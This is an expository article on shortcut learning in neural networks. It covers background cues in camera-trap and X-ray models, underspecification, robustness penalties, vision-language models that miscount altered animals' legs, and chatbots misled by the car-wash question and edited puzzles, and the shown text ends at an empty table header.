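A developer who compares the two rules on photographs from the usual settings will choose the background rule, and a training program that minimises the average error will produce the same rule.

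### Camera traps in new places

Beery and colleagues measured the effect of new surroundings with camera traps, which biologists fix in one place and which heat or movement triggers. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. The study used 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal, such as bobcats and coyotes, from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

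The network mislabelled 19.1% of the animals at the familiar places and 41.0% at the new ones. All the cameras were in one region with the same wildlife, and the overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so label shift probably doesn't explain the difference. But individual cameras photographed very different mixes of species, which makes the background a useful cue during training. If one camera mostly photographs coyotes, a network can do well there by recognising the place.

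Cropping each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced the error to 8.1% at familiar places and 19.6% at new ones. The error was still more than twice as high at new places, so the background can't be the whole explanation. A crop still contains some vegetation, and the lighting and type of camera also vary between places. Pose mattered in at least one case, where the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar position as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84.

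The ability to find animals carried over to new places better than the ability to name them. A detector that only had to draw a box around the animal scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar places and about 71 at new ones. When it could use all the pictures taken each time the camera was triggered, it scored about 85 at both.

Some of these pictures are hard for people too, because the animal is dark, blurred or half hidden. Biologists often check the next picture in the burst, and Beery and colleagues did not measure how well people do with only one picture. But pictures from the familiar places were difficult in the same ways, so difficulty alone is unlikely to have doubled the error.

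### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room at many different positions, and ran a leading object detector on the results. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. Adding the elephant also changed the results for other objects in the room. The detector stopped detecting a cup and a book in some versions, and in one it changed a chair's label to couch.

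They then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in small steps. At 20.6% of positions, the detector's boxes for the original objects no longer matched its earlier ones, even by a loose standard. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered one of the original objects. When it covered none of them, the mismatch rate was 4.5%.

Some of the errors look like shortcuts based on context. When Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects within a single picture, detectors mistook a cow's foot near a television for a remote, and part of a plant near a person's hand for a handbag or a cup. The researchers also suggest that errors may come from the unnaturally sharp edges that pasting leaves, or from the way detectors discard boxes that overlap a more confident one, which means that losing one box can bring back another.

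In another experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues, a different detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra, even after they blacked out everything outside the cat's box. The label changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the parts of the box that weren't cat, and then to "dog" when they filled the area outside the box with random noise. Noise has no association with dogs, so the detector was evidently mixing nearby pixels into its description of the cat. The pasted elephant may have interfered in the same way, which makes it weaker evidence for learned shortcuts than the camera traps are.

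### Why training settles on the easy cue

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the problem with drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on them did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

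At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could use shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures favours shape, although people assume it is the intended rule. Which rule a network learns depends on which is easiest for it, given its design, data and loss function. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the position shortcut. But such networks rely heavily on texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant".

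The cow example shows how the loss function contributes. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that always answers 50:50 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses only the background, and gives a probability of 95% to the animal that usually goes with it, has an average loss of

−0.95 × ln 0.95 − 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

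A network can remove about 71% of the loss by using the background alone. Three-quarters of the remaining loss comes from the few animals in unusual settings, and a large network can reduce that part by memorising those photographs. Geirhos and colleagues say this loss function encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

Animals find shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising given their poor colour vision.

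### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A radiologist who changes hospitals doesn't have to relearn what pneumonia looks like. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether the same is true of neural networks. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

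They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The 0.931 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. The rule did well because in most pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

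Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, so removing the token would not have solved the problem. Differences in equipment or image processing may leave traces throughout the picture. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell every time whether an X-ray came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards, where pneumonia was more common.

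Zech and colleagues then tested whether the pneumonia networks used this information. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 on patients in Indiana. With a rate of 5% at both, it scored 0.739 and 0.732. The gap nearly disappeared once the hospital no longer predicted the disease, which is strong evidence that the network had been using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

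Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the scores there are uncertain by almost 0.1 either way. The network trained on the full, unbalanced data scored higher there than the one trained on balanced data, 0.815 against 0.732, probably because it had many more X-rays. Discarding data to balance the hospitals can make a model less accurate even if it removes a shortcut.

### COVID-19 models and the marks on the film

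During the pandemic, researchers built many models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often from data with an even stronger shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such models learn. They copied the usual approach by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH. Because the positive and negative cases came from separate sources, a model could classify every X-ray correctly just by recognizing its source. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, but its positive and negative cases also came from separate collections.

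Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources. DeGrave and colleagues report AUCs of 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset, depending on which one the networks had trained on. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also did not disappear when the researchers counted Spanish cases as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

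To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected each answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the picture and arrows added for publication. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that such a large change was very unlikely to happen by chance. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources sat or stood differently.

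Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If COVID-19 was more common among men at both, a network meant to detect the disease could score above chance at both by recognising men. Some of its accuracy at a new hospital may therefore come from cues unrelated to the lungs.

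The networks in these experiments date from 2018 to 2021, so the results don't show how often current medical models use such cues. But any model can reduce its training error by using them if its data on sick and healthy patients come from separate sources.

### Equal test scores and different rules

Sometimes the training data provides no basis for choosing between the shortcut and the intended rule. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a perfect rule based on shape and a rule based on background both score 100%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. Those models may behave very differently on other data, and chance can determine which one the developer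 gets.

In other cases the data favour the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the ordinary test. Two networks trained in the same way should then share the same defect, whereas with underspecification we would expect them to differ.

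D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the parameters' starting values, among other things. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

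The copies' accuracy had a smaller spread, 0.2 points, on ObjectNet's photographs of objects in unusual positions and rooms. But two of the copies gave different labels to 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Larger networks first trained on 300 million images were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

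D'Amour and colleagues saw the same pattern in a medical system. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random seed. The networks' results varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly on the new type.

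A developer could use this variation by training several copies and keeping the one that does best on a stress test, which checks one particular kind of change. This needn't reduce ordinary accuracy, but it won't help much if all the copies do badly on the test. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, and a copy two standard deviations above average would recover about five of them.

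### Breaking the link with better data

The most useful new examples are those in which the shortcut fails, such as cows on sand. Beery and colleagues gained little from more pictures of the same places. Accuracy on cropped animals at new places rose from 80.6% to 83.4% when they used all the pictures from their ten training cameras instead of a quarter of them. Going from two cameras to ten also made little difference, but they expected far more than ten to narrow the gap between familiar and new places. This might happen if varied backgrounds help in the way that varied poses did with unusual poses.

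A year later, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, recommended a more practical approach. A general detector finds the animals, and a classifier then learns the species from a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. The new region becomes part of the training distribution, so the classifier does not have to generalise to it. Transfer between regions was still an unsolved problem in 2026, when *WildIng* (2026) tested a model designed for changes of region on Beery's American pictures and a collection from the African savanna.

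For medical images, the equivalent is to collect images of both sick and healthy patients from each hospital. DeGrave and Janizek recommend this in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek says in the article that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a sizable one.

Developers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before they use it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each check for one type of cue. If a detective can separate COVID-19 cases from other cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these checks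 could still contain shortcuts that no detective was built to find.

### Training on the worst group

When collecting new data is impractical, developers can change what the training program minimises, for example to the error on the worst-performing group. In the cow example, 1,000 photographs fall into four groups: 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. The background rule gets every animal in the two small groups wrong, so its worst-group error is 100%, compared with 10% for the shape rule. Worst-group training therefore selects the shape rule, even though that rule has a higher average error.

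The two small groups contain only 50 photographs, which a large network may again memorise. If those groups are empty, the background rule makes no errors, and worst-group training leads a network to learn it just as ordinary training does. The COVID-19 datasets have empty groups too, because neither contains any positive cases from the same source as its negative cases.

### Penalties for unstable cues

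Another approach rewards cues that work equally well in different environments, such as different farms or hospitals. One version adds a penalty for unequal errors:

objective = average of R₁, …, Rₘ + β × variance of R₁, …, Rₘ

Here Rᵢ is the average loss in environment i, and the developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. Suppose the background rule is wrong about 1% of the animals at one farm and 10% at another, while a shape rule is wrong about 8% at both. The background rule has the lower average error rate, 5.5% against 8%. But with β = 20 and the error rate as the loss, its objective is 0.055 + 20 × 0.002025, or about 0.096, where 0.002025 is the variance between farms. The shape rule has no variance and scores 0.080, so training now selects the shape rule.

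But if cows stand on grass equally often at both farms, the background rule has the same error at each, and the method doesn't penalize it. The method can detect an unstable cue only if the training environments differ in how well that cue works. If all the photographs were taken by day, comparing the farms can't reveal whether a rule depends on daylight.

Related methods are designed to remove information about the environment from the network's internal features. Beery and colleagues adapted one for their cameras and saw no improvement. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods can't work on the usual COVID-19 data, where the source and the diagnosis coincide, because removing information about the source also removes information about who is ill.

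### A 2026 test on unfamiliar molecules

In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of both kinds on a shift that the training data did not represent. Their models predict properties of possible drugs, such as whether a molecule dissolves, damages the liver or passes from the blood into the brain. Developers usually test such models on molecules whose central framework of rings is absent from the training data. Zheng and colleagues built a harder test from the molecules farthest from the rest, with the fewest close neighbours. Across six tasks, the median increase in error was 87%.

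The basic network's failure on the blood-brain task resembles the one with the swapped cows and camels. Its AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.409, which is worse than guessing. In the training data, 86% of the molecules could enter the brain. In the test, that share fell from 65% among the least remote molecules to 14% among the most remote, while the network's average predicted probability of entry rose from 0.71 to 0.91. A more powerful network reached an AUC of 0.659, so the reversal was not inevitable, but it too did much worse than on the usual test.

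The penalties made almost no difference. A penalty on unequal errors and a version of worst-group training each changed the error by about 0.01% or less on average. A new penalty that Zheng and colleagues designed for this problem reduced it by 0.16%, which is indistinguishable from zero given the variation between runs. One would expect this result if the training groups did not differ in the way that mattered, although chemistry is very different from photographs and other penalties might do better there.

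Zheng and colleagues also kept the strength of each penalty fixed. Tuning it on the remote molecules might have helped, but would have meant using the test data to choose the method. A developer would need some examples of a new kind of molecule before tuning a penalty for it.

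## Pictures of animals with an extra leg

A model can also take a shortcut by relying on what it has learned about the object. Dogs nearly always have four legs, so a model that recognises a dog can give the number of legs without counting them. Recalling and counting give different answers only if the dog has some other number of legs, so researchers have made pictures of such animals.

### Ninety-one altered animals

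For *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a list of 100 well-known animals. They then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and add a leg. They kept only the pictures in which the legs were clearly visible, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern of the others.

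Five vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of 66 unaltered pictures, but averaged only 17% accuracy across the seven kinds of altered picture. The illusion questions raised that average because they had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50% on them. The average for the other six kinds was about 11%.

Animals were among the hardest of the seven kinds of picture. The models counted the legs correctly for 1.0% of the birds and 2.5% of the mammals. They gave the usual number of legs in 94% of their answers about animals, and these answers made up about 96% of their errors on animals. Across all seven, the expected but wrong answer made up 76% of answers and about 91% of errors.

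People did well on these pictures when they had time to look. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. People who had two seconds gave the right number of legs for 94% of the altered animals. With 0.2 seconds, they were right for only half and gave the usual number 34% of the time. Hurried people therefore make the same mistake as the models, though less often.

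### CounterCount

A model that says "four" for a five-legged dog may have recalled the usual number, or it may have miscounted by one. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test, with 554 pairs of pictures, to separate these explanations. Each pair has an ordinary picture and a copy in which an image generator changed the number of one part. The altered copies include a rabbit with four ears, a giraffe with five heads and a car with six wheels. Most of the numbers are small because models count small numbers best. The researchers checked every pair by hand. Each question offered four options, including the correct number and the usual one.

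| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |

The models chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors gave the usual number. If they had just miscounted, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, about a third of the errors would have given the usual number. The question format made little difference, since accuracy on the altered pictures was 46.8% when the models had to supply the number themselves.

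The comparison somewhat favors people. Each human answer is the majority vote of 25 annotators, who had all passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect unusual numbers. But these advantages can't explain much of the 48-point gap, since individuals in the earlier study scored 94% after a two-second look.

The models did worst on subjects whose number of parts varies least. They gave the usual number for 73% of the altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of the altered buildings. A spider always has eight legs, whereas the number of chimneys varies between cottages, so a model has a weaker prior for buildings. The comparison is confounded because crawling creatures also have more parts to count. Accuracy fell from 69% for altered pictures that showed two of the part in question to 20% for those that showed seven or more.

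Models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for 64–67% of pictures in which the generator had removed a part and 22–36% of those in which it had added one. A missing leg, unlike an extra ear, leaves nothing in the picture to detect. In ordinary photographs, a leg that isn't visible is usually hidden behind another one, so a model that assumes it is there is usually right. However, the models that Vo and colleagues tested missed nearly every extra leg. Those models were older, and each animal had only one extra leg.

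### Five tests of the cause

Alzahrani and colleagues then made five changes, one at a time, to find out why models fall back on the usual number. The table gives the average effect on the altered pictures in percentage points.

| Change | Models tested | Correct answers | Answers giving the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic name in the question | 16 | almost none | almost none |
| Blurring all but the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
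| Warning about altered pictures | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question "How many legs does this parrot have?" hardly changed the results, so the name in the question is not the main trigger for the answer "two". The models must be recognising the parrot in the picture. Words can still strengthen the prior. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name across the top of their pictures, accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

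Blurring everything except the legs makes the animal harder to recognise but leaves its legs as easy to count. If poor counting were the only problem, this shouldn't help, so the improvement suggests that recognising the animal causes some of the errors. However, the blur may also help by showing the model where to look, and an unblurred leg can still be enough to identify the animal.

A model might also detect the fifth leg but answer "four" because it takes the question to be about dogs in general, or treats the leg as a flaw in the picture. A warning should clear up this misunderstanding. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy rose only to 53.8%, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the errors. People's accuracy barely changed with the same warning, from 97.5% to 97.8%, but they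 had already seen altered pictures in their trial.

Four open models improved only slightly when Alzahrani and colleagues let them write out their reasoning before answering. This suggests that answering too quickly isn't the main cause of those models' errors, although Alzahrani and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, fast and intuitive human thinking. On some of their questions, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. The longer reasoning may not have caused the fall, because models may reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them.

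The last test measured attention inside the models. A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model, which combines these numbers with the question to produce an answer. Attention is the weight that the language model gives each patch in this process. In one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the counted parts received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In another, Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 20%.

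That is only a correlation, so the researchers raised the attention themselves. A patch with score z gets a share of attention proportional to eᶻ, so adding ln α to the score multiplies its weight by α before the shares are rescaled to sum to 1. If the counted parts start with 10% of the attention and α is 2, their new share is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. The researchers did this in the 5–10% of attention units that already focused most on the marked parts and in some versions hid the rest of the picture from those units.

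All 14 open models improved, which is the main reason Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have some of the evidence but underuse it. Changing the weights adds no information about the picture, so the resulting correct answers must rely on evidence the encoder had already passed on. The size of the gain is less certain, because they tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. None of the five changes recovered more than about a tenth of the 42-point gap, so the tests don't establish that unused evidence accounts for most of the gap.

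The main results also have limits. Only two of the 16 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, were closed. The researchers switched reasoning off for the main results and later tested only four open models with it on, so the study can't show how well a leading commercial model does when it reasons at length. It is also very hard to find two natural photographs that differ only in the number of an animal's legs, but the edited pictures used instead may be unusual in other ways that affect a model.

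### Recalling instead of counting, or counting badly

Vo and colleagues found more direct evidence that an encoder can register the extra leg. They took a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, and trained a simple classifier on its encoder's output to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right 95% of the time, but the full model output "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The classifier's accuracy may overstate what the encoder registers about legs, because the procedure for making these pictures edits only the five-legged animals. The classifier may have detected traces of the editing, much as the pneumonia networks learned to identify the hospital.

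Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, treat a model's answer as a mixture of several ways of reaching it. In a simple version with two, the model recalls the usual number with probability w and otherwise counts, with accuracy c. Recall always gives the wrong answer for an altered picture, so

accuracy on altered pictures = (1 − w) × c

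A model can therefore fail because it recalls too often or because it counts badly. To distinguish these causes, Wang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, such as pictures of other animals with their correct leg counts. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to count, but they can show it that the task is to count. With 16 examples, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27 points on altered pictures and 3 points on ordinary ones, averaged over questions about legs, colours, shapes, directions and positions. The difference between these gains is weaker evidence than it appears, because accuracy on ordinary pictures had little room to improve.

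Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that recognising the animal interferes with counting. When they hid the image patches whose internal values corresponded to the animal's identity, Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on counting questions rose from 41% to 59%. Hiding the same number of random patches helped less.

Worked examples helped less when the altered animal had four or five legs. They also gave no consistent benefit for counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number. The difficulty in these cases seems to be counting itself.

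The balance between the two problems differs between models. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, the share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but only 8% of all its answers were correct. By the formula above, its counting accuracy c was at most about 10%. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. In CounterCount, the models were right about 81% of the time when they didn't give the usual number, so they could evidently count most of those parts.

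### Repairs and newer models

Having a model locate each part before counting works well for legs. Moondream-2B, a very small model, can return a list of coordinates, one for each leg, and the length of the list is the count. It counted correctly for about 74% of the altered animals in the test by Vo and colleagues, compared with 2% for the five much larger models. A bigger model, Molmo-72B, was right 90% of the time when it pointed to the legs, but across all the tasks it pointed in only about half of its answers. The method does not work well for every kind of image, since Moondream-2B got only 17% of the altered logos and 2% of the game boards right.

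Extra training helps mainly with the problem it covers. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that training two small models on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals raised their accuracy on the altered animals from 0% to 22–35%. The gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent. AlexNet showed a similar pattern after training on unusual poses.

Newer models have improved unevenly. GPT-5 correctly answered questions about 85% of the altered chess positions but only 5% of the altered animals. Of the models tested in CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma-4 31B scored highest on altered pictures, at 64.6%.

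*Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly counted the legs of a six-legged cat and passed three similar tests. The pictures were crude drawings made with a few lines of code, and the cat drawing included the words "Count carefully!", so the results reveal little about realistic pictures. None of the studies of altered objects tested GPT-6 Astra. It scored low on the counting questions that Su and colleagues collected, but those questions don't use pictures in which the count differs from a familiar number, so the score doesn't show how often it would miss a fifth leg.

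### When a prior helps

Relying on a prior is often sensible. Suppose a camera on an assembly line photographs car wheels that should each have five nuts, and one wheel in 10,000 has only four. The camera is poor, so the inspection system counts four nuts on 1% of the complete wheels. It always counts correctly when a nut is missing. Out of a million wheels, it will count four nuts on 100 defective wheels and on about 10,000 complete ones. A count of four is therefore right only about 1% of the time, so a system designed to be right as often as possible should answer "five" even when it counts four.

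If a better camera lets the system miscount only one complete wheel in a million, about 99% of its counts of four are correct, so it should report them. A prior should carry less weight as the evidence gets clearer. The extra legs in these experiments were clear enough for people to count in two seconds, but the models still gave the usual number.

The harm done by each kind of error also matters. Even with the poor camera, the factory may prefer to check about 100 good wheels by hand for each defective one it catches, because a missing nut can cause a crash. A system that always answers "five" is right about 99.99% of the wheels but never finds a defect. The CounterCount models also overlooked missing parts more than any other kind of change.

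Tests on material closer to such uses give similar results. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) altered pictures that included common and industrial objects, clothing and brain scans. In the scans, they replaced the tumour with the same region from a different type of scan, and a model had to detect the mismatch. GPT-5's average accuracy across all the material fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The questions reminded the models of what is normal before asking about the picture, which probably made the task harder. Enlarging the relevant area helped these two models, but it had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

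A factory can check for this problem by removing nuts from some wheels and measuring how many of those wheels the system misses.

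## Easy questions worded like harder or more familiar ones

In early 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Models that say a five-legged dog has four legs give the usual answer instead of the one the image shows. The chatbots did something similar with text. The question they were asked looks like many others in which a short distance is a good reason to walk.

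### Walking to the car wash

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich required each model to choose between walking and driving to a car wash and to give a reason. On the first try, 42 of the 53 chose walking. He then asked each model ten more times. Thirty-three chose walking every time, five chose driving every time, and the other 15 varied. Only about 20% of these 530 answers were right.

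The results don't follow the usual ranking of models. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right, while the small and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite always was. A single correct answer was also weak evidence that a model would be right again. Perplexity's Sonar first answered that driving was better, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten tries, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

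The models probably took a shortcut by judging from the distance alone. This usually leads to good advice, because the purpose of the trip hardly ever matters when people ask whether to walk or drive to a place 50 metres away. The wrong answers fit this explanation, since they cited the short distance, the fuel saved and the benefit to the environment. The need to bring the car isn't stated in the question, so people infer it from what they know about washing cars.

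Some models came close to this inference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it.

The question is also harder for people than it looks. Wunderlich had a polling company put it to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. If all the wrong answers came from careless clicking, 57% of the participants would have had to answer at random, which seems too high. Some people probably made the same mistake as the models, just as people who saw an altered animal for a fifth of a second often gave the usual number of legs.

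Many models still got the question wrong in later polls by Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of the 49 models that voted chose walking. In another poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving when Opper asked it alone, and explained that the distance was irrelevant because the car had to be at the car wash. The polls are undated, so they don't show how the newest models answer. A correct answer is also weaker evidence of good reasoning now, because people have discussed the question and its solution widely online, and newer models may have trained on those discussions.

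### Making the model state the goal

Jo looked for instructions that would correct the answer by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question 20 times under each set of instructions. With no instructions, or with only a request to act as an expert adviser, the model never recommended driving. When Jo added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it recommended driving 30% of the time. When Jo instead told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it did so 85% of the time, even though these instructions contained no information about the car.

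The model's answer seems to have depended on how it had first described the task. In all 17 correct answers, it had described the task mainly in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, but in the three wrong ones it had focused on the person. A language model produces its answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" is the natural continuation.

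This can only work if the reasoning comes before the answer. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 tries with the same short instructions. When Jo placed the four steps inside a commercial interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The long prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, and in one case the model recommended walking before correctly working out that the car had to be there.

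Jo concludes that the method fails because the model answers too early. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the profile that scored 0%, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The long prompt also made the model play a job candidate and follow many other rules, any of which might have distracted it. Jo ran the model with extended reasoning switched off, and both studies used only this one question.

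### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

The car-wash question resembles a common type of question, but a question can also resemble one particular text that a model has probably seen many times. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles from the internet so that each had an obvious answer, and called the results "unpuzzles".

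One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting takes one chameleon away from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. For every chameleon to be maroon, there would have to be 0 purple and 0 yellow ones, so the difference between those two colours would have to be 0. It starts at 2, and steps of 3 can't take it to 0. The other two differences start at 2 and 4, so the same argument rules out the other colours.

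Malek and colleagues changed the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15. Each purple chameleon can now meet one of the 15 yellow ones, and all 30 turn maroon, making the whole island maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the method for the original puzzle and never mentioned this pairing. It found that the argument about steps of 3 no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. This reasoning is incomplete, because an outcome that one argument fails to rule out may still be impossible for another reason.

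Ten models averaged 80% on the original puzzles and 44% on the unpuzzles. The drop ranged from 13 points for OpenAI's o3 to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A model could fail on an unpuzzle because it recalls the original puzzle's solution, or because it can't solve even the easy version. To tell these apart, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 of the unpuzzles, changing the setting and vocabulary but keeping the logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third team. The solution is again to pair off the two equal groups, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle. If models failed only because they couldn't solve the easy version, rewording should not help.

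| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
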